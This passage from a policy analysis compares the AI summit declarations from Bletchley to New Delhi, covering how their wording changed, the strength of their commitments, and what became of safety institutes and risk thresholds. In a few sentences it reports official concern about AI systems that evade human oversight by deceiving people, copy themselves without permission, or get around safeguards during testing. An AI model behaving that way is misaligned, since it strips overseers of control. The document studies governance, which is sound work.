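The disappearance of risk and frontier language is the strongest result. The rate for "risk" falls from each summit to the next, from 15.9 to 5.9, 1.3 and 0, and it still does if the ministers' statement is used for Seoul. "Frontier" is absent from Paris onwards, although its count for Seoul depends on which text is used. The zeros for both terms in the New Delhi declaration are unaffected by its length, and no reasonable treatment of titles, headings or compound words would change them. Anda Bologa correctly observed for CEPA that this declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". It also contains neither "safe" nor "safeguards".

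The use of safety words also seems to have declined, but later than the raw counts suggest. Their frequency was about the same at the first two summits, lower in Paris and zero in New Delhi. The Paris figure may overstate the attention safety received there, because two of the six safety words are in one sentence praising the work done at Bletchley and Seoul, and another two are in lists of desirable qualities for AI.

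The rate of innovation words rose from 1.8 at Bletchley to 7.3 at Seoul, then fell to 3.8 in Paris and rose slightly to 4.5 in New Delhi. The Seoul peak comes from repetition of a fixed formula. All five innovation words in the leaders' declaration occur in either "safety, innovation and inclusivity" or "safe, innovative and inclusive". Counting the formula once would reduce Seoul's rate to 1.5, the lowest of the four summits.

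The ministers' statement is a better guide here because it has a chapter on innovation and uses the formula only twice. Its rate is about 4, close to those of Paris and New Delhi. The counts therefore fit a single increase after Bletchley, with little change since, rather than growth from summit to summit. But the counts are very small, with two matches in the Bletchley text and four in the New Delhi text.

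The word "inclusive" did not become more common either. From 5.3 at Bletchley, its rate rises to 7.3 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, where all five uses come from the same formula, but falls to about 3.4 in the Seoul ministers' statement, so the direction of change between 2023 and 2024 depends on the choice of text. The Paris rate is 5.0, almost the same as Bletchley's. The word does not appear in the New Delhi declaration, although the text opens with the belief that the benefits of AI should be "shared by humanity" and has a chapter called "Access for Social Empowerment", two passages that a search for "inclusi" does not find.

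## What the words mean in each text

Reading the counted words in context shows what governments meant by them at each summit and where a theme continued under another word. It also changes the result for two themes, safety and inclusion.

### Risk

The governments at Bletchley began with the risks of AI in everyday areas such as housing, employment and justice, and the risk of manipulated or deceptive content. They then turned to frontier AI, where they saw danger in "intentional misuse" and in "unintended issues of control", meaning systems that act against the intentions of the people who build or use them. They were concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and catastrophic harm, and noted that frontier models may also amplify risks such as disinformation. Twelve of their 18 mentions of risk are in passages about frontier AI, and the other six concern AI in general.

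The leaders at Seoul mentioned risk four times but named no particular risk. Two of the mentions are in the term "risk-based", which describes regulation with stricter rules for more dangerous uses. The other two are in the general phrases "broad range of risks" and "benefits and risks of AI".

The Seoul Ministerial Statement has the most detailed account of severe risks in any of the summit texts, although risk words are less frequent in it than in the Bletchley Declaration. In the copy from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, the ministers recognised that AI might help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also considered systems that evade human oversight by deceiving people or by copying themselves without permission.

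The Paris text mentions risks only once, in a promise to keep addressing the risks of AI "to information integrity". Disinformation was already on the Bletchley list, but the Paris participants didn't connect it to the most capable models. They also discussed several problems without calling them risks, including market concentration, inequalities, the effects of AI on workplaces and its use of energy, so a count of one understates how many problems they saw. None of those problems involves weapons or a loss of control.

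The nearest equivalent in the New Delhi declaration is half a sentence that closely resembles a passage from the first summit. Governments at Bletchley affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". The New Delhi participants noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The New Delhi text has "security aspects" where Bletchley has "risks", and "remains important" where Bletchley has "especially urgent". It also makes the point in a subordinate clause rather than as an affirmation. The shared wording suggests that someone adapted the earlier text, although stock phrases are common in diplomatic documents.

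"Security aspects" is so vague that readers have to decide what it covers. An AFP report, *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026), introduced the passage as a cautious statement on safety risks, from misinformation and surveillance to devastating new pathogens. The declaration mentions none of these. Anyone who relied on the report could easily conclude that 90 countries had warned about engineered pathogens in February 2026.

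### Safety

Safety words appear in names, in the Seoul formula "safety, innovation and inclusivity", and in lists of qualities such as "safe, secure and trustworthy". In the remaining cases, the signatories make a point about AI safety itself, such as who is responsible for it or what research it needs.

The table sorts every use of "safe" and "safety" in the UK government's copies of the Bletchley and Seoul leaders' declarations, the Australian copy of the ministers' statement, and the Canadian Prime Minister's copy of the Paris text. New Delhi has no column because its declaration contains neither word.

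| Use of the word | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Seoul ministers | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a name | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Part of the Seoul formula | 0 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| One item in a list of qualities or topics | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Unrelated to the safety of AI | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Statement about AI safety itself | 13 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 25 | 6 |

In one sentence, the Seoul leaders supported both the creation of AI safety institutes and cooperation on safety research. The word "safe" appears in a list, in their call for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" design and use of AI.

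In the Paris text, two of the three list items are in strings of adjectives, and the third comes first in a long list of topics for "global reflection", alongside sustainable development, human rights and gender equality. One of the two statements credits the earlier summits with progress on AI safety. The other is that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". Online platforms use this term, often with the same capital letters, for their work against abuse and harmful content. The Paris text may use it in that sense too, since the same paragraph ends with the promise on information integrity.

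This sorting changes the timing of the decline. When we remove only names, the frequency of safety words hardly changes between Bletchley and Seoul, then falls by about half in Paris. The rate of statements about safety itself falls earlier. It is 11.5 per 1,000 words at Bletchley, 2.9 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, about 6 in the Seoul ministers' statement and 2.5 in Paris. The rate therefore drops between the first two summits whichever Seoul text we use, by about three-quarters with the leaders' text and almost half with the ministers'. If the leaders' text is the right comparison, most of the decline had happened by May 2024.

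Another reader might sort some cases differently, since calling for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI could count as a statement. Moving all the list items into the last category would give rates of 12.3, 4.4, about 10 and 6.3. Bletchley would still have the highest rate, but Paris would fall between the two Seoul texts. The leaders also had less reason to discuss safety in the body of their declaration because they had attached an annex on AI safety science.

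Governments at Bletchley wrote that "safety must be considered across the AI lifecycle" and treated safety as a condition for enjoying the benefits of AI. The leaders at Seoul adopted a formula that made safety one of three "inter-related goals", giving innovation and inclusivity the same standing. In a word count, this change appears as five more mentions of safety, although it arguably made safety less prominent.

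### From "safe" to "secure"

Safety usually concerns the harm a system can cause, including by accident. Security concerns protection against people who attack a system or use it for attacks. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice is unsafe even if nobody has tampered with it. If thieves can copy a model, it is insecure, however harmless its answers are. The two overlap in deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make a weapon.

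The Bletchley Declaration uses "security" only in "food security" and "cybersecurity", and never describes AI itself as secure. The UK government's copy of the Seoul leaders' declaration uses "secure" twice, as does the Paris statement, each time directly after "safe". The Seoul ministers' statement uses "safety and security" four times, which suggests that the ministers regarded them as different things. In the New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, "secure" and "security" occur three times in the body and once in a heading, always without "safe". Its phrase "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" looks like the older phrase with "safe" removed and "robust" added.

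Comparing the topics governments discussed under safety in 2023 with the 2026 text helps show whether the subject changed along with the word. The Bletchley topics were misuse, loss of control, testing, the responsibility of frontier developers, and research. Testing remains in the New Delhi text, where participants recognised a shared platform of "tools, benchmarks and best practices" called the Trusted AI Commons. Research is reduced to the clause about understanding security aspects. The responsibility of developers has a weak counterpart in "industry-led voluntary measures". Misuse may be included in "security", but nothing corresponds to loss of control.

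The Trusted AI Commons is the best evidence that part of the subject survived under a new name. In December 2025, India's government press office, Press Information Bureau (2025), announced discussions about an "AI Safety Commons for the Global South" (a common term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) with shared datasets, benchmarks and governance resources. The working group responsible for it still had the name "Safe and Trusted AI" in an official statement of 8 February 2026, reported in Free Press Journal's *'India AI Impact Summit 2026' To Focus On 7 Chakras* (2026). Two days later, the Council of the European Union circulated the revised draft, which had the heading "Secure and Trusted AI" and the name "Trusted AI Commons".

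The contents of the Commons stayed close to the original plan. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi, describes the Commons as an open repository of technical AI safety resources, including evaluation tools, methods for reducing bias, and frameworks for red-teaming (trying to make a system misbehave in order to find its weaknesses). CPPR counts 22 countries and UNICEF as endorsers, including Britain but not the United States. A search for "safety" in the declaration misses this project, even though it concerns AI safety.

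In the podcast *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, Singh and Ravindran (2026) rejected the view that the summit had left safety behind. Balaraman Ravindran, the computer scientist who chaired the working group, argued that trust is broader than safety because people must also be able to see that AI is safe. He estimated that more than 60% of the summit's events dealt with matters such as access, safety and cross-border collaboration. The estimate is hard to use as evidence about safety because it includes access in the same total, and Ravindran was defending his own group's work.

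Ravindran's account also supports the view that the subject changed. He thought it would be wrong to start with a tiny existential risk in countries where AI could improve basic health care and education. The Commons is meant to help such countries test whether AI systems work properly for their populations. This is a safety concern, but a different one from the misuse and loss of control that worried governments at Bletchley.

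The meaning of "security" had also shifted by 2026. Singh and colleagues report that the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. They write that such institutes now test models for national security risks, including cyber and biological threats. Governments at Bletchley had singled out the same two fields as safety concerns. An official who knew this history could reasonably take "security aspects" to include the most severe kinds of misuse.

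The rest of the sentence suggests a narrower meaning, because the participants also recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", which most naturally means protecting those systems from attack. Neither meaning clearly covers a model that escapes human control without an attacker. The change of word therefore seems to have partly changed the subject, with testing still included, misuse included only on some readings, and loss of control left out. Cyberattacks and biological dangers had also been on the agenda from the beginning, so it is hard to accept Bharadwaj's suggestion, in the collection by Singh and colleagues, that India broadened the earlier focus on safety to include security.

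### Frontier

The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models", including foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The definition also covers narrow systems, built for a specific purpose, if their capabilities could cause harm. Both kinds must match or exceed the capabilities of "today's most advanced models". Taken literally, this fixes the threshold at the level of November 2023, which many ordinary models have since passed. The governments presumably meant a threshold that moves as the technology improves.

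The passages on frontier AI distinguished the declaration from older agreements. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the Future of GenAI*, compared the declaration's list of general concerns, such as fairness, privacy and human oversight, with earlier international texts on AI. All of these concerns except manipulated and deceptive content were already in agreements such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

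We can check whether later texts dropped the idea or only the term by looking for any passage that treats the most capable models differently from other AI. The Seoul leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI. The ministers extended the idea to models with "highly advanced agentic capabilities", meaning those that can carry out long tasks on their own.

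The Paris statement has no such passage, but the participants noted "the voluntary commitments launched" at Bletchley and Seoul. These include the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, so the text still refers to the idea indirectly, through companies' earlier promises.

The New Delhi declaration contains neither the term nor the idea. Its phrase "foundational AI resources" is about access, despite sounding similar to "foundation models". An undated pre-summit background note by IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, lists datasets, computing infrastructure and "advanced models" as examples of critical resources that more countries should be able to use. It presents the most advanced models as something to share, whereas the Bletchley declaration presented them as the main source of danger.

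The word "frontier" still appeared elsewhere at the summit, in the title of the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) presented these company pledges under the heading "A pair of safety commitments", although they concern usage data and testing in different languages. In their title, "frontier" describes the kind of company that signed and does not suggest that its models are dangerous.

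### Innovation

A government can treat innovation as a goal to pursue or as a reason to limit regulation. The Bletchley Declaration uses each meaning once. In the opening paragraph, governments welcomed efforts to promote growth, sustainable development and innovation. Later they recognised that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, one that "maximises the benefits and takes into account the risks". Here "pro-innovation" is meant to discourage rules that are stricter than necessary.

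Innovation is a goal mainly in the Seoul leaders' formula, but also in Paris, where the participants wanted to make innovation thrive while "avoiding market concentration". This condition leaves room for governments to intervene against dominant companies, so innovation there is hardly an argument for less regulation. The Paris text uses the word twice more, once in a list of topics and once in the phrase "energy-friendly AI innovation".

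The New Delhi declaration uses "innovation" in both senses again. The participants recognised "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest", which is close to the British wording of 2023. The IndiaAI note is more direct, and its section on safe and trusted AI warns about relying only on regulation that "may stifle innovation". Both the first declaration and the latest therefore use innovation as a limit on regulation, which a rising count of the word would hide. But the New Delhi declaration balances innovation against the public interest, rather than against risk as at Bletchley.

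The New Delhi text also differs in whose innovation it refers to. Two of the four matches are "locally relevant innovation" and "local innovation", both in passages about wider access to AI. A third is in the title of a set of guiding principles. The two local cases are also about including countries that don't yet have strong AI industries, which would be missed if they were counted only under innovation.

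### Inclusion and access

"Inclusive" has two main meanings in the summit texts. It can describe who benefits from AI, as in "inclusive economic growth", or who takes part in discussing it, as in "inclusive global dialogue". Three of the six cases at Bletchley are about taking part, as are two of the four in Paris. The Seoul leaders used the word only in their formula, without explaining it, though they also promised to "actively include" a wide range of stakeholders. In an essay in the collection by Singh and colleagues, Charukeshi Bhatt argues that earlier summits were more concerned with the number of stakeholders than with who they were. The counts support this only in part, since half of the cases at Bletchley and Paris are not about taking part.

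The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "inclusive", "equitable" or "sustainable", but writers describing it often add them. Singh and colleagues write that it centres on "voluntary, inclusive, and ethical AI governance", but "voluntary" is the only one of those adjectives in the text. News On AIR reported that the benefits of AI must be "equitably shared", where the declaration says only "shared". These writers probably recognised the theme from the declaration's contents or from how the hosts presented it. According to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026), India's IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said the aim was to enable AI services and technology to "reach everyone in society".

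Counting access words can test whether the theme is really there. Three suitable stems are "access", "afford" (affordable, affordability) and "diffus" (diffusion, the spread of a technology to new users). "Adoption" is less suitable because the Seoul leaders' text uses it only once, about the UN adopting a resolution. With headings excluded as before, the New Delhi declaration has 7, 3 and 2 matches for the three stems, 12 in total. The other three declarations have totals of 1, 0 and 1.

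The New Delhi matches occur in five of the seven thematic parts. The participants wanted affordable internet connections, access to the resources needed to build AI, and testing tools "that all can access". One match is in the name of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Without the stem "diffus", the total would be 10, still far above the others. The one match at Bletchley is "accessibility", in a list of areas where people already use AI, so it barely relates to this theme.

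The Seoul ministers also promised to help with "access to AI-related resources", but as part of industrial policy. They put this promise in their chapter on innovation, not the one on inclusivity, and mentioned small companies, startups and universities as beneficiaries. In the New Delhi text, access is part of development policy, and the main beneficiaries are "all countries".

### Word lists chosen after reading

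The access count suggests that a concept can grow while its usual word disappears. "Inclusive" is a general label, and a drafter who writes seven chapters on specific ways to spread the benefits of AI may no longer need it. The planning documents support this explanation, since the pillar called "Inclusion" in IndiaAI's note became "Access for Social Empowerment" in the declaration. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of documents from the summit, also includes an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, so the governments that launched it had plainly not lost interest in inclusion when the word disappeared from the declaration.

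Word lists chosen after reading the texts, like these, are open to the usual objection that a different list can give a very different trend. If inclusion means reducing inequality between countries, and the list is "divide", "gap", "inequality", "developing countries" and "capacity", with their plurals, the theme peaks in Paris and disappears in New Delhi. The table shows the number of matches for this list and three others, with the rate per 1,000 words in brackets.

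| Word list | Bletchley | Seoul leaders | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inclusi" | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.3) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| Access words | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 12 (13.5) |
| Inequality words | 4 (3.5) | 1 (1.5) | 8 (10.1) | 0 |
| Words from IndiaAI's note | 7 (6.2) | 6 (8.8) | 5 (6.3) | 7 (7.9) |

The same method can make attention to safety appear to grow. The rate of words containing "secur" or "trust" rises from each summit to the next, from 4.4 to 5.9, 7.5 and 7.9. An analyst who believed that governments had kept their interest in safety could publish this series and defend every word counted, because "secure and trusted" was the New Delhi name for the theme.

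Reading the matches shows that some of these lists are worse than others. The five "secur" and "trust" matches at Bletchley include "food security" and "public trust", and none of the New Delhi matches are about loss of control. By contrast, nearly all of the New Delhi access matches are about making AI or its benefits available to more people. But once the analyst has chosen the words by reading those passages, counting them adds little evidence beyond how often the passages occur.

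The inequality words and the access words also measure different things. Access can improve for everyone while the gap between rich and poor countries stays the same or grows. "Equitable" involves a comparison between people or countries, but "affordable" doesn't have to. The New Delhi participants wanted wider access, but they didn't mention a divide or say which countries were behind. Access is also narrower than the older idea of inclusion, which covers having a say in how governments regulate AI as well as using it. The New Delhi text refers to that part of the theme only through the word "multistakeholder", which appears twice.

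A fairer list would come from a source other than the declarations. The IndiaAI note gives its inclusion pillar the subtitle "Inclusive, Culturally Grounded, and Accessible AI", and its pillar on AI resources begins with "Equitable Access". The last row of the table shows the rates for the stems "inclusi", "cultur", "access" and "equit", taken from these subtitles. They vary between 6.2 and 8.8 without a clear trend. By this measure, governments gave inclusion roughly the same space at all four summits, and the main change was in wording, from "inclusive" to "access".

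This list is not fully independent either. The Indian government was responsible for the note and hosted the New Delhi negotiations, so the note's vocabulary may fit the last declaration better than the others. The two subtitles were also chosen after all four texts had been read. The list is still a stricter test than the access list, because two of its words, "inclusive" and "equitable", never occur in the New Delhi declaration.

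## What the signatories promised to do

Word counts and close reading show which subjects governments wrote about, but not whether they promised to do anything. At Bletchley they resolved to support research on frontier AI safety. In New Delhi they took note of a charter on access to AI resources. Both passages count towards their themes, although a government can take note of a charter without committing to follow it.

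Analysts can deal with this by coding commitments instead of words. A commitment is a passage in which the signatories say they will do something, as opposed to recognising or welcoming it. The coder finds every commitment and records the same facts about each.

### Five questions for each promise

A simple scheme asks:

1. Who acts?
2. What will they do?
3. How strong is the operative verb, the one that fixes how far the signatories bind themselves?
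4. By when will they do it?
5. Who checks whether they have done it?

In their passage on severe risks, the Seoul ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would become severe, according to the copy from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources. They also plan to define dangerous capabilities with these partners. "Plan" is weaker than "resolve", and having proposals ready by the Paris summit is only an "ambition". The passage doesn't assign anyone to check their progress.

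The questions adapt a framework from the study of international relations. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, describe how closely an international arrangement resembles law. They use three dimensions:

- Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties.
- Precision is how clearly the rule defines the conduct it requires.
- Delegation is how much authority the parties give to outsiders, such as courts, to interpret the rule, apply it or settle disputes.

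The question about verbs corresponds roughly to obligation, the questions about actors, actions and deadlines to precision, and the question about checking to delegation. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, was explicitly non-binding but moderately precise. A summit declaration could therefore contain exact promises without becoming a treaty.

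The four summits would look almost identical on the original scale. Abbott and colleagues put the Group of 7 in their lowest category, with low values on all three dimensions, and the AI summit declarations belong there too. They define obligation as legal, and "resolve" creates no more legal obligation than "take note". A scale of verbs measures smaller, political differences within that category.

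No official ranking of diplomatic verbs exists, so the coder has to set one before starting. The ranking used here has three levels: strong ("resolve", "commit" and "will"), medium ("plan" and "intend") and weak ("aim", "seek" and "strive"). Related nouns such as "intent" have the same level as their verbs. "Recognise", "support", "welcome" and "take note" are not ranked because they don't commit anyone to future action. In 2001 the UN General Assembly decided that "takes note of" signals neither approval nor disapproval.

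The verb can also mislead if the rest of the sentence weakens it. Abbott and colleagues cite the UN climate convention, whose parties must limit greenhouse gases, but only after considering their own priorities and circumstances. The Bletchley Declaration has similar conditions, using "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. In one passage, governments resolved to identify and understand the risks of frontier AI "and as appropriate act". The strong verb covers all three activities, but the condition applies only to acting.

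### Why coding needs two people

Deciding whether a passage is a commitment often takes judgement, unlike finding the word "resolve". For example, the Seoul ministers recognised their "role to establish frameworks for managing risks". One coder might read this as a promise to establish frameworks, and another as only a description of what governments do. If a single person codes all the texts, readers can't tell how much the result depends on that person's judgement.

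The usual remedy is for two people to code the same passages separately and then measure how often they agree. Simple percentages are too generous, because two people who guessed at random would also agree on some passages. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

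Suppose two coders read 20 passages. Both call the same 8 passages commitments and both reject another 8. Each also finds 2 commitments that the other rejects. They agree on 16 of the 20, so observed agreement is 0.80. Each coder calls half the passages commitments. If they had done so at random, they would both have said yes a quarter of the time and both said no a quarter of the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Many researchers want a value of about 0.8 before they rely on a coding, so these coders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rules and try again on fresh passages.

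Disagreements lower kappa more when commitments are rare, as in the New Delhi declaration. Suppose the coders agree on one commitment, reject the same 17 passages, and each find one commitment that the other rejects. Observed agreement rises to 0.90, but chance agreement rises to 0.82, because two people who nearly always say no will usually agree. Kappa falls to 0.44. With so few passages, one changed decision can change kappa a lot, so it is better to calculate it across all the declarations together.

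Coders find it particularly hard to agree on precision. Abbott and colleagues warn that the precision of different wordings is hard to rank except crudely, and point out that an earlier four-point scale of "concreteness" never explained what its points meant. The simplest solution is to ask narrower questions on which two coders will rarely disagree, such as whether a passage contains a date.

### Strong verbs and empty promises

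The table below counts the commitments in the five general texts. It includes only passages in which the signatories are the ones acting and the verb, or a related noun, is on the scale. One person coded the texts, so there is no measure of agreement between coders (kappa), and small differences deserve little weight.

| Text | Strong | Middling | Weak | Total | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
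| Bletchley 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4.4 |
| Seoul leaders 2024 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4.4 |
| Seoul ministers 2024 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | about 9 |
| Paris 2025 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.5 |
| New Delhi 2026 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.2 |

A second coder could easily get a different total for the Seoul leaders, who affirmed a "common dedication" to cooperation and said that they "continue to focus on" supporting an international code of conduct for AI developers. Counting both passages would raise their total from 3 to 5. Coding decisions like these would not close the gap between the ministers and everyone else.

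The Bletchley total consists of four uses of "resolve" and one "will". Governments resolved to work together on the broad range of AI risks, to intensify cooperation on frontier AI, to support a research network, and to sustain a global dialogue while continuing safety research. The "will" introduces the governments' two-part agenda on frontier risk.

These promises combine firm verbs with vague objects. It is hard to see how a government could break a promise to "intensify and sustain our cooperation". Most of the Bletchley promises fall close to the least precise end of Abbott and colleagues' scale, where rules are so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies with them.

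The mismatch between verb and content is worse in the New Delhi declaration, where both commitments use strong verbs. In the text from India's Ministry of External Affairs, the participants "will work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity, and they "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations". The second commitment has about as strong a verb as any in the Bletchley Declaration but almost no content. Scoring only the verbs would make the few promises of 2026 look as strong as those of 2023.

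The Seoul ministers' statement has the most safety words of the five texts, but its firmest language is mostly in other chapters. The ministers wrote four times that they were "committed to" something, such as giving small companies and researchers access to AI resources or promoting AI education, and all four cases are in the chapters on innovation and inclusivity. In the safety chapter, they "plan" to share testing data and "aim" for compatible methods. The thresholds promise, in the closing part of the statement, also uses "plan". The only safety promise with a strong verb is a resolution to advance future reports on AI risk.

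### The main promises side by side

The next table applies the questions to the main promises and to the initiatives that governments mentioned but did not commit to. It leaves out the question of who checks, because none of these passages names anyone to do it.

| Text | Who acts | What they do | Operative verb | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Signatories | Support a research network on frontier AI safety | Resolve | No date |
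| Bletchley | Each country, partly together | Identify frontier risks and build policies for them | Will focus on | No date |
| Seoul leaders | Signatories | Promote safety research by linking safety institutes | Strive | No date |
| Seoul ministers | Signatories with companies, civil society and academia | Identify thresholds of severe risk | Plan | Before the Paris summit, as an ambition |
| Seoul ministers | Signatories | Advance future reports on AI risk | Resolve | No date |
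| Paris | "Founding members" | Run a platform for public interest AI | Have launched | Already begun |
| Paris | The International Energy Agency and unnamed partners | Observe the energy impact of AI | Welcome | No date |
| Paris | Nobody named | Create a network of observatories on jobs | Recognise the need | No date |
| Paris | Participants | Start a UN dialogue and scientific panel on AI | Reaffirm commitment | No date |
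| New Delhi | Nobody named | Promote access to AI through a charter | Take note | No date |
| New Delhi | Nobody named | Share testing tools through the Trusted AI Commons | Recognise | No date |
| New Delhi | Participating institutions | Connect institutions that use AI for science | Take note | No date |

The Paris participants wrote mostly about things that already existed or that others would do. The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the declaration says that founding members "have launched" the public interest platform but doesn't list them, so a signatory country may not be involved in it. It names no founder for the network of observatories on jobs. These items are still more concrete than the Bletchley promises, because anyone can later find out whether a platform or an observatory exists.

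The New Delhi declaration goes further in the same direction. Participants "take note" of initiatives six times and "recognize" others. The declaration covers ten products, including a charter, two shared collections of resources and two playbooks. "Voluntary" appears ten times, describing these initiatives, guidelines in general or, in one case, measures by industry. "Non-binding" appears three times, always describing these products and never the declaration as a whole. The drafters took care not to make endorsing the declaration look like joining the charter or anything else it mentions.

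Every summit's declaration mentions some kind of research network, which makes it easier to see how the verbs changed. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support a network for research on frontier AI safety. In Seoul, leaders said they would "strive" to promote safety research through networks of institutes. In Paris, participants recognised the need for knowledge about jobs and suggested a network of observatories. In New Delhi, they took note of an International Network of AI for Science Institutions, whose purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI in research.

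The verb becomes weaker at each step, and the networks' focus moves from making AI safe to studying its effects on work and then to using it. Networks are easy and familiar things for a summit to produce, so their survival is weak evidence of agreement on anything else. The comparison also depends on which Seoul passage is used. In the annex to their declaration, the leaders had a "shared ambition" to develop an international network on AI safety science, which is arguably no stronger than "strive".

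### Safety institutes and the scientific report

The first summit's declaration does not mention two of the summit's best-known results. The British government later told Parliament that it had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute and a "State of the Science" report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The nearest passages in the declaration are about "developing relevant public sector capability" and scientific research, so anyone who coded only that text would miss both projects.

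Safety institutes and the scientific report both first appeared in the texts at Seoul. The leaders supported efforts "to create or expand" safety institutes, and the ministers noted the interim version of the report and resolved to advance future ones. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had such an institute or something similar by October 2024: Britain, the United States, Japan, the EU, Singapore, France and Canada. All seven had joined the Seoul leaders' declaration, which may suggest that the promise worked.

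The timing makes this doubtful, because Britain and the United States had announced their institutes in November 2023, and the Japanese and EU bodies date from early 2024. At Seoul these governments were supporting a policy they had already adopted. Setting up an institute was also a modest promise. Araujo and colleagues report that the British, American and Japanese institutes had no regulatory powers, and that the American one had only $10 million for 2024/25, while Britain had set aside £100 million until 2030.

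Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions safety institutes or the scientific report, but work on both continued. The British and American institutes carried on under new names that left out "safety". The full report came out in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and a second edition followed in February 2026, just before New Delhi.

The Paris participants reaffirmed plans for a different source of scientific advice, an independent panel at the UN, and for a UN dialogue on AI governance. Governments had already agreed to both in the Global Digital Compact. The panel is meant to cover more than safety. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) describes the panel's subject as the risks, opportunities and social effects of AI.

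A meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 fulfilled this promise. The European Union's statement there, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it the first dedicated gathering of all UN members on AI governance. The meeting was due to receive the panel's first assessment, and a second session will follow in New York in May 2027, according to ANI's *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

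The New Delhi declaration mentions neither the panel nor the dialogue. DFRLab found the omission striking, since both are meant to become the UN's central venues for AI governance. India did not oppose the process, however. IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026) reports that the Indian minister Kirti Vardhan Singh told the Geneva meeting that such a dialogue must take place at the UN. He also spoke of an AI future that is "safe, secure, trustworthy, and inclusive". Two of those words do not appear in the declaration from the summit his government hosted in February.

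### What became of the thresholds

The promise on thresholds was prominent, and it is the best test of whether the governments did what they wrote because it is the only one with a deadline. The UK government announced in its press release that 27 nations "commit to work together on severe AI risks", although the ministers had only written that they "plan to collaborate". In the same press release, it described the deadline more accurately as an "ambition". Coders should work from the adopted text, since a host has good reason to make its summit's results sound firmer.

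Before the Paris summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds* urged the countries that had endorsed the ministers' statement to agree on first steps towards a shared international approach. The Paris statement doesn't mention thresholds.

Some work did take place at the Paris summit, where the OECD and Britain's AI Security Institute held an expert discussion. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the discussion, which included participants from AI companies, the EU AI Office, and the nuclear and aviation industries. They considered whether AI could have limits like those in aviation, where American rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing. Several thought this would be difficult because AI systems are new, change constantly and have many uses, so there is little data on past accidents. Others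 objected that the nuclear industry had also been young when its experts began to discuss thresholds.

The experts left some questions open, including how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one. They noted in their account that the terms have no universally accepted definitions. AI developers had meanwhile set their own thresholds in their safety frameworks. The ministers had aimed for governments to have proposals ready by this point, and a technical workshop was a much smaller result.

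The idea came back outside the summits in September 2025, when more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and experts called for international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). A year later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around safeguards during testing, the kind of behaviour the Seoul ministers had listed as possible in 2024.

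In the appeal, the signatories ask for mandatory testing before a model's release and for states to consider a new international body. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that this body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Britain, France and India, which had each hosted a summit, did not sign, and neither did the United States, China or Japan.

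Unlike the summit declarations, the appeal answers the question of who checks. But its main requests are for AI companies to accept testing and for UN members to consider creating the body. The signatories accepted much less obligation themselves, even though they proposed more delegation than any of the summits did, which shows that the dimensions can vary independently.

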